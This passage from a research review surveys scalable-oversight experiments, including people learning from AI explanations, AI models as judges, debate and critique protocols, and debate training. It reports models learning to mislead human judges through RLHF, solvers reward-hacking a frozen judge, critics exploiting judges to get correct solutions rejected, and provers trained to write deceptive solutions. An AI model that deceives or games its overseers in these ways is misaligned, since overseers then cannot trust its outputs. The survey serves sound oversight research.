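People can also learn from an AI before they start judging. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained people to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the reviews came from real guests of Chicago hotels, and half from online workers who had imagined a stay. A simple statistical model classified 86% of the reviews correctly.

Some participants read guidelines, for example that genuine reviews say more about specific places such as the bathroom. Others practised on ten reviews, judging each one before seeing the correct answer and the model's verdict, with the words that had influenced the model highlighted in green or red. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

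After training, the groups averaged about 60%. All did better than the untrained group, but the difference was significant only for people who had read the guidelines alone or practised on randomly chosen reviews. Choosing examples so that important words came up repeatedly did not help. People liked the combination of guidelines and these examples best, and about 90% called it useful, but it was no more effective than the other tutorials.

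In a second experiment, trained people scored about 70% when they could see the colored highlights during the test. Adding the model's verdict made no significant difference. Only 26 of the 320 people with colored highlights beat the model on the reviews they judged, so most would have done better by accepting its verdicts.

The practice reviews somewhat resembled worked examples, with an attempt before each solution, but they lacked the reasons that a good worked example gives for its steps. People learned that "Chicago" was a sign of a fake without learning why, and one participant in an earlier pilot could find no "rhyme or reason" in the highlighted words. People who have only imagined a stay probably name the city because they have no details to mention. A judge who understood this would know that "Chicago" means something different in a review comparing a New York hotel with one in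 Chicago.

### AI errors, stronger AI and longer delays

None of these experiments showed what people learn from an AI's mistakes. The AI was always right in the nutrition experiments, and the model was right on all ten reviews in each set of practice examples. The exercise experiment included wrong recommendations, but its final test did not separately measure what people had learned from them. When a recommendation was wrong, the predicted foil was also a wrong exercise, so the contrast never included reasons against the right answer.

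An aid that teaches well could also teach errors well. If an AI gave the layperson only the general rule on acceptances, without a verdict, they might remember a wrong answer better because they had worked it out themselves. In their discussion of the exercise experiment, Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the AI is confident, but that would not help when the AI is confident and wrong.

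The experiments also used simulated AIs, simple models, or language models that are now old. Most of the facts they taught, such as that avocados are fatty, fit into a sentence that anyone can understand, but a current model may reach its answer by reasoning that a novice can't follow without weeks of study. In another experiment by Lai and colleagues, people judged reviews better with tutorials and highlights from a simple model than with those from a more accurate but more complex one. But a current model could probably predict a particular person's misconceptions better than one set of weights for everybody.

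The experiments on nutrition, exercise and fake reviews all tested people within minutes of training. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a much harder test, in which people judge new claims on topics they have not practised, months later and without the AI. It cites a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which talking with an AI improved people's judgments at the time, but their accuracy without it fell over the four weeks. That study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the decline.

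## Experiments with AI models as judges, and with explainers trained to convince

Experiments that follow people for weeks are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a weaker AI model play the human judge and a stronger model play the AI that needs oversight. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 for a comparison that covered nine tasks and took about five million calls to AI models, far more than people could handle in a study. AI judges also let researchers study what happens when a model learns from a judge's verdicts over long training.

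### Models as stand-ins for people

An AI judge may respond to an aid differently from a person. Debate helped people more than it helped AI judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges with human-like personas scored higher than people. The results for people and AI judges were most similar in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both, although the AI judges started at 48% and the people at 60%.

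*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared models with people as judges of more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual people's judgments in some respects, but their overall pattern of judging differed substantially from people's. Kenton and colleagues suspect that AI judges may make debate look less useful than it is, because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly and seldom train them to weigh two sides of an argument.

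These experiments with AI judges can't show anything about retained competence, because the researchers keep the judge frozen. It learns nothing from one question to the next, so it can't pick up a skill from good critiques or lose one by relying on them.

### When the judge can see everything

In the 2024 study, debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat direct answering only when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. Even on those tasks, judges did better when they could read the text themselves. On mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over answering directly when the judge was weaker than the debaters.

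Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where the model defends its own choice. The judge was convinced about as often when the model had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly, so the judge could learn almost nothing from the model's arguments about whether its choice was right. In open debate, where an opponent argues against the model's choice, the judge did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly and much better when it had chosen wrongly.

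In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when an opponent helps a judge who can already see everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

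The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly. They also read the judges' written reasoning to see how often those who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem independently.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
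|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. The size of the gain is less certain than the pattern, because the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions.

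### Checking a critique or trusting it

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check its criticism instead of just summarizing it. The stronger model in all five pairs was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage alone isn't enough.

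Two cases from Elasky and colleagues' *When does debate help a weak judge* show the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure like a family tree, with n nodes. Each node has a subtree, which is the node and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a given number, s. The program treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n. But the top node's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the smallest possible total is 2n − 1.

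Without a critic, the judge tested the program on the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case. The program handled these correctly, and the judge accepted it. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3. The judge then worked out that three nodes need a total of at least 5, saw that the program would miss this, and rejected the program.

In the second case, a program gave the right result for every number except zero, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks that showed the program handling zero separately, although the program contained no such step. The judge dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence, when tracing a few lines of code would have confirmed it.

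The evidence that checking caused the gains is weaker than these cases suggest. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The three successful pairs also contained the most capable models. Earlier, in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful benefit from debate with smaller models. That result would be consistent with an effect of either condition or of capability alone.

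In the successful pairs, judges shown the critique also scored within 3 points of the critic. Copying the critic's verdict every time would therefore have worked about as well as checking it. Checking should matter more when the critic has a reason to mislead, and these critics had none. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a commenter objected that the protocol was a grader with extra support, not adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

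Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. If a judge needs only one good objection, overseers could skip further rounds.

### Letting the AIs settle it

Another protocol gives the judge less to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models to find the point on which their disagreement depended, examine the evidence and change their answers if persuaded. The models had up to five turns, and then a weaker model gave the final verdict. The 620 questions came from three collections of very hard questions, and the researchers kept only those on which the two models initially disagreed and one was right.

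| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall, but debate was a weak baseline. A judge could have scored 50% by guessing, since exactly one of the two answers was right. With both pairs of models, showing the judge two independent arguments worked better than debate, and with the first pair it also worked better than disagreement resolution.

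The judge contributed very little to the 62.1%. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so it almost never caught a wrong one. The result therefore mostly measures how well the two models settled their differences.

That may still be useful to someone who wants the best available answer and can't judge it. Simply following the better model would have scored slightly higher, but a weak judge may not know which model that is. The protocol also assumes that both models are honestly seeking the truth, and Jiang and colleagues accept that dishonest models would defeat it as easily as they would defeat debate. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution, presumably because those judges could learn from the arguments.

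In disagreement resolution, the models get instructions on how to narrow their dispute, whereas in most debate experiments each side argues as it likes. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues examine this looser format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

### Training on a judge's approval

All the experiments so far in this section used existing models without further training. But debate's inventors meant it as a way to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that earn a reward. If the reward is a judge's approval, the model can earn it by being right or by only seeming right, so training can teach it to exploit the judge's mistakes.

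Wen and colleagues tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on human approval and asked people to judge the answers in limited time. After training, the answers were more convincing but not more often correct, and people accepted more of the wrong ones, even though nobody had told the models to mislead. In terms of the likelihood ratio, training had raised the share of wrong answers that came with a convincing explanation.

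Kirchner and colleagues got a better result the same year, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a strong model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could verify. They also trained the strong model, in a second role, to write wrong solutions that would fool the small model, and trained the small model not to be fooled. As training went on, people with little time became more accurate at checking the solutions written to be correct, but less accurate at checking those written to deceive.

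Kirchner and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could reward the model for being right as well as for being convincing, while Wen and colleagues rewarded only approval. The two studies therefore conflict less than they might seem to. Training models to write easily checked solutions looks promising when correct answers are available, but overseers most need help with problems whose answers aren't known.

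### Training with an opponent

Debate training is meant to keep the judge accurate when there are no correct answers to train on. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early experiment with questions about stories hidden from an AI judge. Training models to win debates made the judge more accurate, but training consultants, which argue without an opponent, to persuade the judge did not.

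In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker model, whose weights stayed fixed, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the share against. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to train the model.

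When the solver trained on the judge's verdict without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept its gains.

The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward depended on the correct answer. The stability of training with debate matters more than the 2-point gain, because developers who have no correct answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

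However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it soon won nearly every debate, and the benefits appeared only after the researchers restricted what it could write. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation unless developers impose such restrictions. These restrictions can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

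The researchers used correct answers to train the model to recognize wrong solutions, and it learned to do this well, but it improved slowly when they trained it to convince the judge of the truth. A critic may therefore recognize a wrong answer and still be unable to convince a weaker judge that it is wrong. Irving and colleagues feared this might happen in disputes that only an expert could follow.

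*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar experiment with smaller models and easier mathematics. The solver became more accurate during debate training, and with the weaker of two judges it did better than a model trained without a critic. But that judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of training, because the critic learned to persuade it to reject correct solutions. The results come from one training run per method.

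So the same training can improve an AI's answers and make the judge's verdicts unreliable. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants the AI to answer better and will never use the debates again, but it would be dangerous for an overseer who has to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* tested a lower-compute substitute for training, which was to generate many answers and pick the ones a judge liked best. On programming problems, picking answers by the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the loss. Also picking the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. A round of rebuttals helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. The main analysis used only 28 questions, so these differences between tasks may not hold with more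 questions.

Rebuttals to the critic may help weaker judges more. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found no advantage from a rebuttal with their usual judge, but a clear one when they weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length. If the same holds for people, novices and people in a hurry might need a rebuttal more than experts do.

### Which results to test on people

The finding most likely to carry over to human judges is that critiques help when the judge can check them. This fits the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which people benefited from evidence they could assess for themselves. A direct test would give laypeople critiques of AI answers, some with a specific check and some without. For the contract question, one group would read that the answer overlooks an exception, and another would also get the textbook page that states the exception.

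Some of the critiques in such an experiment would have to be wrong, because when a critic is always right, a person who trusts it looks the same as one who checks it. If the critic is right 80% of the time, a person who copies it scores 80%, while one who catches half its mistakes and never overrules it wrongly scores 90%. Researchers could also vary whether the critic is better than the judges, to separate the two conditions that always went together in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

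One critique is less likely to be enough for people. Judges in the New York University debates sometimes went wrong by stopping too soon. Later rounds could give them new evidence from the hidden story, whereas Elasky and colleagues' judges had all the evidence from the start. Researchers could test this by stopping randomly chosen debates after the first critique, on questions with and without a hidden text.

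People would probably also accept an answer that two AIs had agreed on, perhaps almost as readily as GPT-4o-mini did. To test whether people ever catch a shared mistake, researchers would need many questions on which the AIs agree on a wrong answer. Comparing these people with a second group who read only the two original arguments would show whether seeing the agreement makes people stop looking for errors.

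The studies by Wen and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues used human judges, so they are the best evidence on how training affects how well people can check a model's work. Debate training should be tested on people too. Researchers could save copies of a model at several stages of training, with and without a critic, and ask people to judge its solutions without knowing which stage they came from. People might be harder to fool than a frozen AI judge because they can notice a trick and warn one another about it, or easier to fool because they get tired and have less time to read.

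Afterwards, the same people could judge new solutions without a critic, alongside people who had practised without one. Someone who has often seen a critic test a program on zero may start testing zero themselves, or may wait for someone else to suggest it.
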